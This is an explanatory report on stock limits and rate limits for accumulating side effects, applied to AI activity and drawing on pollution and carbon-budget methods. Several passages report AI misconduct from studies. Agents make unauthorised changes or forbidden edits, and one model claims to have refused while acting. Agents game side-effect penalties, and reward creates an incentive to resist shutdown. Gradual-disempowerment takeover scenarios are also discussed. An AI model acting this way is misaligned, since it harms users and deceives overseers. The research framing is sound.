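# Stock limits and rate limits for accumulating side effects of AI activity

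## What a stock limit and a rate limit each restrict

A side effect of an activity is a change the activity causes that is not its purpose. Some side effects, such as the noise of a drill, end with the activity. Others build up, as exhaust gas does when it stays in the air after the engine stops and the next day's exhaust adds to it. A stock limit caps the accumulated total of such an effect, while a rate limit caps how much anyone may add per period, such as a day or a year. Governments already apply both kinds of cap to pollution.

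AI systems raise the same choice. They acquire computing power and money, gain market share and shape what people believe, and a company can run many copies at once, each adding a little to the same total. Few writers on AI use the terms stock limit and rate limit, so applying pollution-control methods to AI relies largely on inference. Which cap protects people depends mainly on how fast the effect fades, and a short equation shows exactly how.

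### Stocks and flows

A bathtub is the usual classroom example. Macmillan's *Stocks and Flows*, a textbook figure, defines the water in the tub as a stock, a quantity at a given moment, and the water coming out of the tap as a flow, a quantity per unit of time. Water leaving through the drain is also a flow.

A stock limit on the bath is a line on the side of the tub that the water must not pass, however fast it rises. A rate limit is a restrictor in the tap that lets through at most, say, 10 litres a minute, however full the tub is. Because one limit is in litres and the other in litres per minute, whether a line at 150 litres is stricter than the restrictor depends on how long the tap runs and how fast the tub drains.

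### The balance equation

Environmental economists call a pollutant that accumulates a stock pollutant. The course text *Regulation Over Time* describes its build-up with one line, which works for any stock that loses a constant fraction of itself per period:

S(t) = βS(t−1) + e(t)

- S(t) is the stock in period t.
- S(t−1) is the stock one period earlier.
- e(t) is the amount added during period t.
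- β (beta) is the persistence, the fraction of a stock that survives from one period to the next. It lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the stock was 100 units last year. If 80% of it survives and people add 10 units this year, the new stock is 0.8 × 100 + 10 = 90 units. The stock falls even though people are still adding to it, because they add less than the 20 units that fade.

Substituting the equation into itself over and over gives the whole history of the stock:

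S(t) = e(t) + βe(t−1) + β²e(t−2) + … + βᵗS(0)

An addition from three periods ago counts for β³ of its original size, which is about half when β is 0.8 and 97% when β is 0.99.

Now suppose that every period adds the same amount e. Starting from nothing, with e = 10 and β = 0.8, the stock runs 10, 18, 24.4, 29.5, 33.6 and so on. The increases shrink because a larger stock loses more: a stock of 20 loses 4 per period and a stock of 40 loses 8. At 50 it loses 10, exactly what comes in, and there it stops changing. This is the steady state, which Vancouver Island University's *More on Residence Times and Box Models* (2008) defines as the condition in which inflow equals outflow. To find it in general, call the steady level S* and put it on both sides of the balance equation, since the stock is the same this period as last:

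S* = βS* + e, and therefore S* = e/(1−β)

*Simple Mass-specific Rates* uses the same method for a stock that changes continuously, setting the rate of change to zero so that inputs equal losses. Math Insight's *A model of chemical pollution in a lake* gives a physical example, in which a factory releases an amount R of a chemical each day into a lake of volume V with daily outflow F. The amount of chemical in the lake levels off at RV/F. The ratio F/V is the share of the lake that drains each day, so it corresponds to 1−β, and the two formulas agree. The final amount doubles if the release doubles and halves if the outflow doubles.

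A stock can take a long time to reach its steady state. Subtracting S* from both sides of the balance equation shows that the gap between the stock and S* is multiplied by β every period. In an exercise from Vancouver Island University, a pollutant builds up in a lake with a rate constant of 0.069 per day, or a half-life of about 10 days, and reaches 91% of its steady level after 35 days. For an effect with a half-life of 10 years, reaching 91% would take 35 years, and measurements from the early years would show a stock far below the level that current additions will eventually produce.

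When β = 0, none of the stock carries over to the next period, so S(t) = e(t) and the stock is just the latest addition. *Regulation Over Time* calls this a pure flow pollutant. When β = 1, the whole stock carries over, so it grows by e every period for as long as the additions continue. There is then no steady state, and the formula e/(1−β) doesn't apply because it divides by zero.

### From half-life to persistence

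Scientists more often report how long an effect lasts as a half-life, the time in which half of a stock disappears if nobody adds to it. After h periods without additions the surviving fraction is β multiplied by itself h times. Setting that equal to one half gives the conversion:

βʰ = 0.5, and therefore β = 0.5^(1/h)

The half-life and the accounting period must be in the same unit. An effect with a half-life of 10 days has a persistence β of 0.933 in an account updated daily and 0.616 in one updated weekly, so a β quoted without its period is meaningless.

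| Persistence β | Half-life in periods | Steady state if each period adds 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | nothing survives one period | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 1,000 |
| 1 | infinite | none; the stock rises by 10 every period |

The additions are identical in every row, but the resulting stock differs by a factor of a hundred between the first row and the fourth. For long half-lives, the steady state is about 1.44 times the half-life times the addition per period, so doubling the half-life roughly doubles the steady state.

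### A rate limit without removal

Suppose a rule caps total additions at R per period and everybody uses the full allowance. Let β be the fraction of the stock that remains from one period to the next. If β is below 1, a stock that starts from zero can never exceed R/(1−β), so the rate limit also caps the stock without anyone having to measure it. If β equals 1, the stock after t periods is the starting stock plus R × t. It eventually passes any ceiling, and the rate limit only determines when.

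US rules on spreading sewage sludge as fertiliser set both kinds of limit for the same substances. Sludge carries traces of metals, which do not decay. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines an "annual pollutant loading rate", the most of a pollutant that anyone may apply to a unit of land in 365 days, and a "cumulative pollutant loading rate", the most that anyone may ever apply to it. Despite its name, the cumulative rate is close to a stock limit. For lead, EPA's *Regulatory Determinations for Pollutants in Biosolids* gives 15 kilograms per hectare a year and 300 kilograms per hectare in total, so a field that received the full annual amount would reach the total in 20 years. For all eight elements that have both limits, from arsenic to zinc, the time is between 20 and 20.5 years. If there were only an annual limit, lead applied at the full amount would pass 300 kilograms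 per hectare in the twenty-first year and keep accumulating.

The annual cap applies to sludge that people sell or give away in bags, according to FindLaw's copy of the regulation, while the cumulative cap applies to bulk sludge. The 20-year figure therefore comes from comparing two rules and does not describe the life of an actual field. The cumulative cap also counts all the lead ever applied, including any that rain or crops have since removed, so it is stricter than a cap on the lead still in the soil.

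A rate limit also allows the same addition whether the stock is low or already dangerous, which is a problem even for effects that fade. If earlier activity left a stock of 500 and the rate limit corresponds to a steady state of 100, the stock can remain several times higher than intended for many periods, even though every addition is within the limit.

### A stock limit and sudden filling

A stock limit closes both of those gaps, but it doesn't restrict how quickly the total is used up. A cap of 100 units allows one unit in each of a hundred periods or all 100 on the first day. On its own, the cumulative limit for lead would permit all 300 kilograms in a single year, twenty times the annual limit for bagged sludge.

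Whether the speed of accumulation matters depends on what the effect damages. Lead in soil does much the same harm whether it came in one load or twenty. But if a town loses a thousand jobs over twenty years, people have time to retire, retrain or move, which they would not have if the jobs disappeared in one month. A stock limit would treat both cases the same because the total number of jobs lost is the same.

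Once a stock reaches its cap K, the cap works as a rate limit. In the next period βK remains, so additions can total at most (1−β)K, the amount that faded. If K is 100 and β is 0.9, that is 10 units per period. If β is 1, nothing fades and additions must stop permanently. The federal sludge rule works this way. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, nobody may apply more bulk sludge to a site once any one of the cumulative limits has been reached there. If β is 0, nothing carries over, so the stock equals the latest addition, and a stock limit and a rate limit with the same number are the same rule.

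### Why totals matter for AI

Suppose each instance (one running copy of an AI system) adds 0.01 units of some effect per day, an amount any reasonable reviewer would approve. A hundred thousand instances together add 1,000 units a day. If 99% of the effect remains from each day to the next, the stock grows towards 100,000 units, which inspecting a single instance would not reveal.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) make the corresponding point about conversations in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. In their example, which they offer as an illustration and not as evidence that this happens, a user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the assistant may make other explanations harder for the user to consider. They also warn that accumulation is more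 than a count of small failures, because repetition can make an answer seem more credible, and details that a user shared for separate tasks can reveal more in combination. The balance equation treats units as interchangeable, so it fits this kind of harm only roughly. They also observe that a later response can correct an earlier one, which the equation can represent as a removal from the stock.

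Some authors think the total could become catastrophic. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts the familiar picture of a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine with an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic instability, gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) groups her account with the "gradual disempowerment" that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles, until the loss is effectively irreversible. He objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out strikes,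 regulation, political movements and changes of mind, although disruptive technology has provoked organised resistance since the Luddites broke power looms in 1811. This slightly overstates the case against Kasirzadeh, whose schematic graph does include local recoveries, though she expects them to be too weak to prevent collapse.

The disagreement can be expressed fairly well as a balance equation, though none of these authors writes it that way. Jedlička argues that society removes a good part of the damage in each period, which would put β well below 1. Kasirzadeh argues that the capacity for self-correction diminishes as impacts build up, which would make β rise with the stock. She uses a thought experiment set in 2040 and he uses historical analogy, and neither relies on a measurement of how fast such damage fades. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly puts the burden of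 proof on anyone who argues for an existential outcome. They have to explain how human options become permanently unavailable, which in the equation means showing why β would reach 1.

The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* raises a more practical doubt. If the process is gradual, people will understand it much better once it has started and can respond then, perhaps with the help of powerful AI. The post also argues that the most convincing versions of the story depend on AI systems with the wrong goals, or end with power in the hands of a few humans. Waiting is reasonable if β stays constant. An example with invented numbers shows what happens if Kasirzadeh is right that it does not. Suppose β is 0.9 while the stock is below 50 and 0.98 above that. With additions of 4 per period, the stock settles at 40. With additions of 6, it would have settled at 60 had β stayed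 at 0.9, but once it passes 50 it fades more slowly and heads for 300. Cutting additions back to 4 at that point still leaves the stock on course for 200. To bring it back under 50, additions would have to fall below 1.

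## Deciding what counts against the limit

The balance equation requires a figure for how much AI activity adds in each period, but most side effects have no meter that measures this amount. Whoever sets the limit must choose a unit, a baseline, and a place to measure the effect, and decide whether to subtract fading and repair from the total.

Much of the technical work on these choices dates from 2018 to 2021 and concerns reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Researchers subtracted a penalty for side effects from the reward and tested the agents in grid worlds, small games on a board of squares. Today's agents are language models with access to email, files and databases. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied these agents' risky actions in evaluations, while some build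 software that blocks such actions from outside the model. The grid worlds are still useful because they show how a counting rule can reward the wrong behaviour, in cases small enough to check by hand.

### The unit

A limit applies to a total, so side effects that add equal amounts to the total should be about equally bad. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of its waste. The system can lower the penalty by switching to a reaction that makes less waste, even if the new waste is toxic and the old waste was oxygen. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the system may still choose the toxic reaction unless the penalty is so high that it shuts the plant down.

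A unit can also reach its maximum too early, so that further damage is not counted. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested a penalty based on whether the agent could still return to an earlier state. One irreversible act brings this penalty to its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. In one test, the agent had to move a box that blocked its path. Any move incurred the full penalty, so the agent took the shortest route, which left the box permanently stuck in a corner. The agent stopped doing this when the researchers instead based the penalty on how many states it could no longer reach.

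Researchers studying language-model agents often count events. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts changes to emails, calendars and support tickets that the user did not authorise. Across 11 models and 201 office tasks, 15.2% of runs contained at least one such change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Events are easy to count, but a stray internal comment counts the same as a message to the wrong customer. About half of the affected runs had an unauthorised effect visible outside the workspace. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, grades each damaging change to a business database by severity and adds a dollar value where the records contain prices. Dollar values can be summed more meaningfully than incidents, but only five of the twenty tasks involve money.

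A count of changes also misses effects that involve no change. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies agents for which reading information removes a later option, much as a referee who has seen the author's name can no longer judge the paper blind.

Effects that accumulate are usually better measured by a physical or financial quantity, such as processor-hours, dollars or share of sales, where one exists. If some kinds of effect are more harmful than others, they can be weighted under a single limit or each given its own. The US sludge rules set separate caps for lead, zinc and other pollutants, so nobody has to decide how much zinc is as bad as a kilogram of lead.

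### The baseline

Measuring an agent's effects requires a baseline to compare the outcome with. If the baseline is the state of things before the agent started, every later change counts against the agent, including changes it didn't cause. In a grid world from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry human while the agent walks to a goal square. Under two of the three penalties they measured from the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the human eating it would have been an irreversible change.

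Two other baselines avoid this. The inaction baseline compares the present state with the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything the agent has already done. If an agent opens a door and then crosses the room, the stepwise baseline compares crossing the room with standing still, with the door already open in both cases.

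Putting both into the balance equation shows that they charge for different things. This reading is an inference from the formulas, which none of these papers expresses in terms of stocks and flows, and it assumes that contributions simply add up. Let o(t) be what everyone else adds in period t and e(t) what the agent adds. The actual stock S and the stock U in a world without the agent are then:

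S(t) = βS(t−1) + o(t) + e(t)

U(t) = βU(t−1) + o(t)

The inaction baseline charges for the difference between them, D = S − U. Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

D(t) = βD(t−1) + e(t)

This is the balance equation applied to the agent's own contribution. The amount counted against the limit in each period is what remains of everything the agent has added, so it falls as the effect fades and falls further if the agent removes some of it. The stepwise baseline compares the stock with βS(t−1) + o(t), what the stock would be if the agent had paused for this one period. The difference is e(t), the agent's latest addition.

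Suppose β is 0.9 and an agent adds 10 units, waits a period, and then removes what is left:

| Period | What the agent does | Inaction charge | Stepwise charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | adds 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | nothing | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | removes the remaining 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | nothing | 0 | 0 |

The inaction charge recurs for as long as the effect lasts. If the agent had never cleaned up, its total penalty would have approached 100. The stepwise charge applies once, when the agent causes the effect, and later clean-up does not reverse it. Some versions of the penalty count changes in either direction, and under those the clean-up in period 3 would add another 8.1.

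The basic stepwise charge misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the breakage isn't charged, because by then the vase would have broken even if the agent did nothing. Researchers therefore added inaction rollouts, which compare simulated futures from the state after the agent's action and the state after doing nothing, with the agent idle in both. In the version from Krakovna and colleagues, each future step counts for a fraction γ of the one before. For a stock that keeps a fraction β of its level at each step, the charge for adding e is e(1−γ)/(1−γβ). With γ at 0.99, the charge is the full e for a permanent effect, about half of e for an effect with β of 0.99, and 1% of e for an effect that vanishes by the next step. The charge therefore depends on how long the effect is predicted to last when it is added, and the agent still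 gets no credit for later repair.

Inaction can be a poor standard for other reasons. If the agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car counts as no harm when compared with inaction. Nobody can observe the world without the agent, so somebody has to model it. The grid-world researchers had a perfect simulator, but nobody has one for a labour market. Lindner and colleagues add that in a chaotic environment any action makes the worlds with and without it diverge, mostly in ways nobody cares about. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular histories.

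When an operator runs many instances of an AI system, each one considered alone may appear to have had almost no effect, because if it had not taken a job, another instance might have. The effects should therefore be measured against a world in which none of the operator's instances acted.

Recent tests of language-model agents often use permission as the baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* lists in advance which changes the user has authorised and counts every other change the agent makes as collateral damage. This method doesn't require estimating what would have happened otherwise, and people largely agree with its results. Three outside annotators, working blind, sided with the benchmark on 72 of the 78 changes for which they reached a clear majority. Older approaches are also still used, as in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which penalises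 a language-model agent for departing from a cautious default action, such as deferring to a human.

Counting only unauthorised effects works well for catching mistakes but poorly for limiting accumulation. A hundred thousand authorised purchases of memory chips would add nothing to the count, yet could raise the price for everyone else. Some version of the inaction baseline is hard to avoid for the effects that a stock or rate limit is meant to control, even though it is less exact.

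### At the source or in the environment

An inspector can measure a pollutant at the chimney or in the air. Similarly, an AI agent's side effects can be measured in the log of what it did or in the database, market or population that it changed. The sludge rules measure at the source, counting the lead that people spread rather than the lead in the soil.

Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World*, compared the two directly by giving a language model judge either the record of an agent's actions or read-only access to the environment afterwards. Of 127 real harms, the judges found 66 both ways, 33 only in the environment and 10 only in the record, and missed 18 entirely. The record alone revealed 60% of the harms, the environment alone 78%, and the two together 86%. In one harm that the record did not reveal, an agent saved a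 decoy payment card in place of the user's, which looks like an ordinary save in a log. In most of the harms missing from the environment, the agent obeyed a bad instruction without leaving a trace there.

These percentages depend heavily on the setting. In web-browser tasks, reading the environment revealed 95% of harms, while reading the record revealed 23%. In a set of general computer tasks, the record revealed slightly more, 67% compared with 64% for the environment. Reading the environment also produced more false alarms in the general computer tasks, with 14 in 86 harmless runs compared with 6 for the record.

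An environment reading needs an earlier reading to compare with. In one test, the judge could not tell a file that the agent had deleted from a file that had never existed. Khurdi avoids this problem by comparing the whole database before and after each run. He found that one family of models made a forbidden change while claiming to have refused, so anyone grading the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal. A source measurement should therefore use the log of executed operations rather than the model's account of them. It also cannot rely on the tools' labels. The common protocol for connecting models to tools lets a provider mark a tool as "destructive", but *Small agents should know what their tools do* points out that these labels are only advisory under the specification.

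Testing one instance once before release and multiplying the result can underestimate the side effects of many runs. No task in Khurdi's study went wrong on every run. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model he tested, made an unapproved change to a company's systems in 5 of 32 runs, so a single test would have had an 84% chance of finding no such change. An operator who relied on that result would record no unapproved changes in the ledger, the running account for the limit, but could expect around 1,600 after running the task 10,000 times.

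Logs show who added how much to an accumulating effect, but not how much is left. Measuring the environment gives the remaining amount without identifying who added it. A rate limit can be enforced using logs alone. A stock limit can too, if somebody estimates β and applies the balance equation, but errors in that estimate accumulate along with the effect. It is therefore sensible to use the logs to count additions against the limit and to correct the total at regular intervals by measuring the environment.

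### Gross or net

Gross counting adds up every effect ever caused. Net counting subtracts whatever has faded or been undone. With β at 0.8 and 10 units added per period, the gross total after 20 periods is 200 and the net total is 49.

The gross total is simple, requires no estimate of how long effects last, and leaves an operator nothing to dispute. But it treats every effect as permanent, so a gross cap eventually halts an activity even if most of its effects have disappeared, and it gives no one a reason to clean up. The gross total also depends on how often someone takes a reading. If an AI system rents 100 processors every morning and releases them every night, daily readings add up to 36,500 a year, while one reading a year, at midnight on New Year's Eve, gives zero.

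Subtracting side effects that fade naturally only requires measuring how much they have faded. Giving an agent credit for deliberately undoing side effects is harder, because it changes the agent's incentives. Two examples from the side-effects literature support opposite conclusions.

In the first example, from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. Under the inaction baseline, the comparison world contains a broken vase, so the intact one counts as a deviation and the agent is penalized for it in every remaining step. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the points. Agents learned to do this under several of the penalties, but none did under the stepwise baseline, because putting the vase back would have gained them nothing.

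The second example comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent has to go to a shop and opens the front door to leave. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes the agent for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whatever it does next. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door and walks on. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a house whose door was never opened, so the agent can avoid the penalty by closing the door. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues recommend the inaction baseline mainly for this reason.

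The examples differ in whether the effect was the point of the task. Saving the vase from the belt was the goal, whereas opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop. The 2020 paper proposes keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, so that it would lose reward by putting the vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward high enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it tolerate new side effects, that many tasks have no clear end, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to avoid being switched off. They concluded in 2021 that the problem was unsolved.

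Giving credit for reversing intended results is less of a problem when people impose the limit from outside. A side effect is by definition not the purpose of the activity, so intended results don't count against the limit and no one gains credit by reversing them. This works only if someone has written down the purpose beforehand.

The age of a side effect also matters. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, argue that undoing a recent change is often desirable, but that reversing an old one can do severe harm because people have since made decisions that depend on it. If a company withdrew an AI tutor years after schools had laid off their teachers, it would nominally remove the tutor's effect but cause another.

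The credit a repair deserves depends on what it restores. *POLAR* (2026), a system that checks whether an agent's actions are reversible, gives full weight to an exact inverse, less to compensation, and none to an action that uses something up or has effects outside the system. Even an exact inverse may not restore everything. In one of Khurdi's tasks, a change needs an advisory board's approval. An agent that makes the change without approval can reset the database field afterwards, but that does not supply the approval. Repairs can also cause damage, such as downtime or legal trouble. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) includes such damage among its criteria for judging repairs. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) scores each action by the loss that would remain after recovery.

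Timing creates another loophole. Naiff and Goel describe a penalty, proposed by Griffin and colleagues in 2022, that rises whenever the agent moves further from the baseline and falls when it moves back. These changes cancel out, so the total penalty depends only on the final state. This is pure net counting, and it would let an operator cause damage for years without a net penalty by cleaning up just before the final measurement. A net total should therefore stay under its cap in every period, not only at the end.

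These cases favour net counting with restrictions. Fading reduces the total at the measured rate, and a repair reduces it only after a measurement of the environment confirms the removal. Gross counting is safer where nobody can check repairs, or where β is close to 1 and the two totals barely differ.

### A budget that renews

One proposal from the same literature went beyond penalties and set an explicit budget. Turner (2018), in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, defines the impact of an action as how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, whether up or down. His unit is the impact of making a single paperclip, c, and the designer allows the agent N of these. The agent rates each plan by how well it achieves the goal, a value u between 0 and 1, minus the share of the budget that its actions use up:

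score = u − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …)/(N × c)

Each p is the impact of one action compared with the stepwise baseline, which is doing nothing at that step. If the total passes N × c, the amount subtracted exceeds 1 and the score drops below zero. Doing nothing always scores at least zero, so the agent stops.

No later action can reduce the total, because every p is an absolute value and so is never negative. Turner states this as a lemma and intends it to prevent the agent from saving a vase and then smashing it to reduce its total. He also keeps past penalties in the sum. Otherwise, an agent could press a harmful button, fail to get the expected benefit, and keep pressing indefinitely, with a clean record each time.

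However, Turner divides time into epochs and resets the sum to zero at the start of each one. Although he does not call the budget a rate limit, it works as one. It uses gross counting within each epoch, and the epoch is the window, the period after which the allowance renews. Permanent effects therefore keep accumulating from one epoch to the next, which is the usual weakness of a rate limit.

Turner himself points out two ways around the budget. An agent could delay an effect until after the epoch ends, or it could wait to act until late in the epoch, when the calculation covers less of the future and so captures less of the long-term impact. Ordinary rate limits have a similar gap between windows. An operator who uses one month's full allowance on its last day and the next month's on the following day adds twice the monthly limit in two days.

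## Estimating how long the effect lasts

Net counting requires an estimate of the persistence β. The estimate is easy to get wrong because several processes can look like an effect going away.

Suppose an AI agent leaves wrong entries in a shop's customer database, and some customers lose their discounts. Customers overwrite some of the errors by chance when they update their details, which is fading. The shop can also pay staff to find and correct errors, which is reversal. After an entry is corrected, the customer may still wait weeks for a refund, and that delay is the recovery time. Some customers will have moved to a competitor and will not come back when the shop fixes its records. This is hysteresis, in which removing the cause does not restore the earlier condition.

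β should include only the errors' natural fading, not their removal by staff. Suppose 10% of the errors fade each week and staff remove 20% of the rest. Someone measuring the decline would find that 72% survive each week and, if the agent adds 10 errors a week, would expect the stock to settle at about 36. But if the shop stops paying the staff, only fading remains, so β is 0.9 and the stock rises toward 100. Recovery time and hysteresis don't affect β because they concern the customers, not the errors. They do affect how low the limit should be, since the harm can continue after the errors are gone, just as a depleted fish stock can take years to regrow after fishing stops.

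### Repeated follow-up measurements

The simplest way to estimate β is to take one batch of an effect, add nothing to it, and measure what is left at regular intervals. If 200 wrong entries fall to 162 after a week and 131 after two, then 81% survived each week. With more measurements it is better to use all of them at once. Without additions, the balance equation becomes a straight line when both sides are put into logarithms:

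ln S(t) = ln S(0) + t × ln β

The analyst plots the logarithm of the remaining amount against time and fits a line. The slope of the line is ln β, so a slope of −0.21 per week gives a β of 0.81.

Often nobody can stop the additions. In that case β comes from rearranging the balance equation:

β = (S(t) − e(t)) / S(t−1)

If there were 100 errors last week and there are 95 now, 10 of them new, β is 0.85. The estimate depends heavily on an accurate count of the new errors. An analyst who noticed only 5 of the 10 would get 0.90.

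Both methods need a comparison group. Human typists also make mistakes, and if the analyst counts those as the agent's, the effect will seem to level off above zero and last longer than it does. Similar records that the agent never touched show how many errors to subtract. The analyst should also track the same records throughout, because a deleted or archived record can look like a corrected one.

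Small errors in estimating β matter most when β is close to 1. With additions of 10 per period, the stock settles at 500 if β is 0.98 and at 1,000 if it is 0.99. If measurements accurate to within 5% show no decline over ten periods, the effect could be permanent, or β could be 0.995, in which case the stock would level off at 2,000. Only a longer follow-up can distinguish these cases, and until then it is safer to assume the effect is permanent.

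### Why one half-life can mislead

The straight line works only if every part of the effect fades at the same rate. Suppose 60 of 100 wrong entries are in active accounts, where routine updates overwrite half of the remaining errors each week, and 40 are in dormant accounts that nobody opens. After one week 70 errors remain, so an analyst who stops measuring then gets a β of 0.7.

| Week | Errors that remain | Prediction from β = 0.7 |
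| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 55 | 49 |
| 3 | 48 | 34 |
| 5 | 42 | 17 |
| 10 | 40 | 3 |

The mistake grows when the agent keeps adding errors. If it adds 10 a week in the same proportions, the errors in active accounts level off at 12, but those in dormant accounts rise by 4 a week for as long as the agent runs. The total after 50 weeks is 212, whereas a β of 0.7 implies a steady state of 33.

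A survival rate that rises from one measurement to the next is the warning sign. Here it rises from 70% in the first week to 79%, 86% and 92% in later measurements. The remedy is to keep a separate account for each part, with its own β, and add the results.

Carbon dioxide leaves the air more slowly as time passes. In climate models, the extra CO2 from a single large release falls by about 40% in 20 years and about 60% in 100 years, and about a quarter is still in the air after 1,000 years. A half-life calculated from only the first 20 years would be 27 years, which predicts that 8% will be left after a century, but in the models, 40% remains. Duke University's *Carbon Dioxide Residence Time in the Atmosphere* (2023) gives a similar early figure, with half of a year's emissions gone after about 30 years. That figure is correct, but using it as a half-life in the steady-state formula would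 be dangerous, because the result would wrongly imply that constant emissions eventually stop adding to the stock.

How long the effect lasts can also depend on how much has already accumulated. *Carbon dioxide and climate impulse response functions* (2013), which compares many climate models, reports that more of each tonne of CO2 stays in the air when the release is larger, and that more stays under present-day conditions than under pre-industrial ones. A β measured while the stock is small can therefore be too low once the stock has grown.

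### Carbon budgets

The warming from CO2 lasts even longer than the gas. When emissions stop, the concentration falls slowly, but the temperature stays roughly the same for centuries. "Demonstrating GWP*" (Lynch, Cain and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to two slow processes that nearly cancel, the climate's delayed warming from past emissions and the ocean's absorption of CO2. A β of about 1 therefore suits an account of warming but not an account of the gas.

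For this reason warming is nearly proportional to all the CO2 that people have ever emitted, and scientists can calculate how much more would bring the world to a given temperature. They call that amount the remaining carbon budget. In this report's terms it is a stock limit on cumulative emissions. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, calculate it for 1.5°C of warming above the level of 1850–1900:

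- Human-caused warming averaged 1.24°C over 2016–2025, and they expect other pollutants to add 0.10°C. That leaves 0.16°C for CO2.
- Each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 causes about 0.45°C of warming, so 0.16°C corresponds to about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of that decade.
- They subtract about 220 billion tonnes, nearly all of it CO2 that people emitted in the second half of the decade. The rest allows for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost.

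The rounded estimate of the budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. Emissions in 2025 were 42 billion tonnes, so the budget would last a little more than three years at that rate.

Forster and colleagues say that the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower depending on how far other emissions fall, a range wider than the budget itself. Their central estimate already assumes that methane emissions drop by about half between 2020 and 2050. If methane emissions fall by less than that, the CO2 budget is smaller.

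A budget for the total also covers the years that a single-year target leaves out. The Canadian Climate Institute's *Taking stock* notes that a target for 2030 sets no limit for 2029 or 2031. Two countries can therefore meet the same target after emitting very different totals, and the total determines the warming.

If the world overshoots, people could in principle pay to take CO2 back out of the air. Budget calculations treat a tonne removed as cancelling a tonne emitted. Forster and colleagues consider this reasonable for a small overshoot, but in some models it holds less well for a large one.

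Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, draw on the same budget. The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that generating electricity for all data centres, not only those used for AI, causes about 180 million tonnes of CO2 emissions a year, or about 0.4% of the world total. The resulting warming accumulates regardless of where the data centre is, but whether water shortages accumulate depends on the water source. The agency estimated that data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, most of it in supplying their energy rather than in cooling them. If a data centre or power plant draws on a river that rain refills every year, little of the shortage carries over to the next year, but almost all of it does if the source is an aquifer that takes thousands of years to refill. A worldwide total in litres therefore doesn't show whether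 the effect accumulates, so each water source needs its own estimate of β.

### Steady methane emissions

Methane traps far more heat than CO2, tonne for tonne, but stays in the air for only about 12 years on average. When a gas loses a constant fraction each year, about 37% is left after one average lifetime, and the half-life is 0.69 times the average lifetime, or about 8 years for methane. The annual β is 0.92, so the methane in the air from a constant source levels off at about 12.5 times the source's annual emissions.

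Lynch and colleagues simulated such a source in FaIR, a simple climate model. They added 4 million tonnes of methane a year, close to the UK's average between 1990 and 2016, to a middle-of-the-road scenario for the rest of the world. The methane concentration rose quickly and flattened after a few decades. Most of the warming also came in those decades, and the temperature then kept rising slowly as the climate adjusted. When they ran the model with CO2 instead, the warming kept growing throughout the 200-year simulation.

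In a second run, emissions stayed constant for 50 years and then fell to zero over the next 50. Much of the warming from methane disappeared as emissions fell. Warming from CO2 only slowed during the cuts, then stayed at the level it had reached.

### Converting methane into CO2

Governments usually report greenhouse gases in a single unit, tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The standard conversion is the 100-year global warming potential, or GWP100, which compares the heat a tonne of a gas traps over a century with the heat a tonne of CO2 traps. For methane it is about 28, so a farm that emits one tonne of methane every year counts as emitting about 28 tonnes of CO2 every year. Emitting that much CO2 every year would keep adding to warming, whereas the farm's methane soon stops adding much.

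GWP* ("GWP star") is an alternative that Myles Allen, Michelle Cain and others developed to fix this. It treats an increase in methane emissions as a single large release of CO2. The reason is visible in the balance equation. If additions rise permanently by one unit per period, a fading stock rises to a new level and stays there. A permanent stock does the same after a single addition. Write E(t) for this year's methane emissions and E(t−20) for those of 20 years ago. The version that Lynch and colleagues use is:

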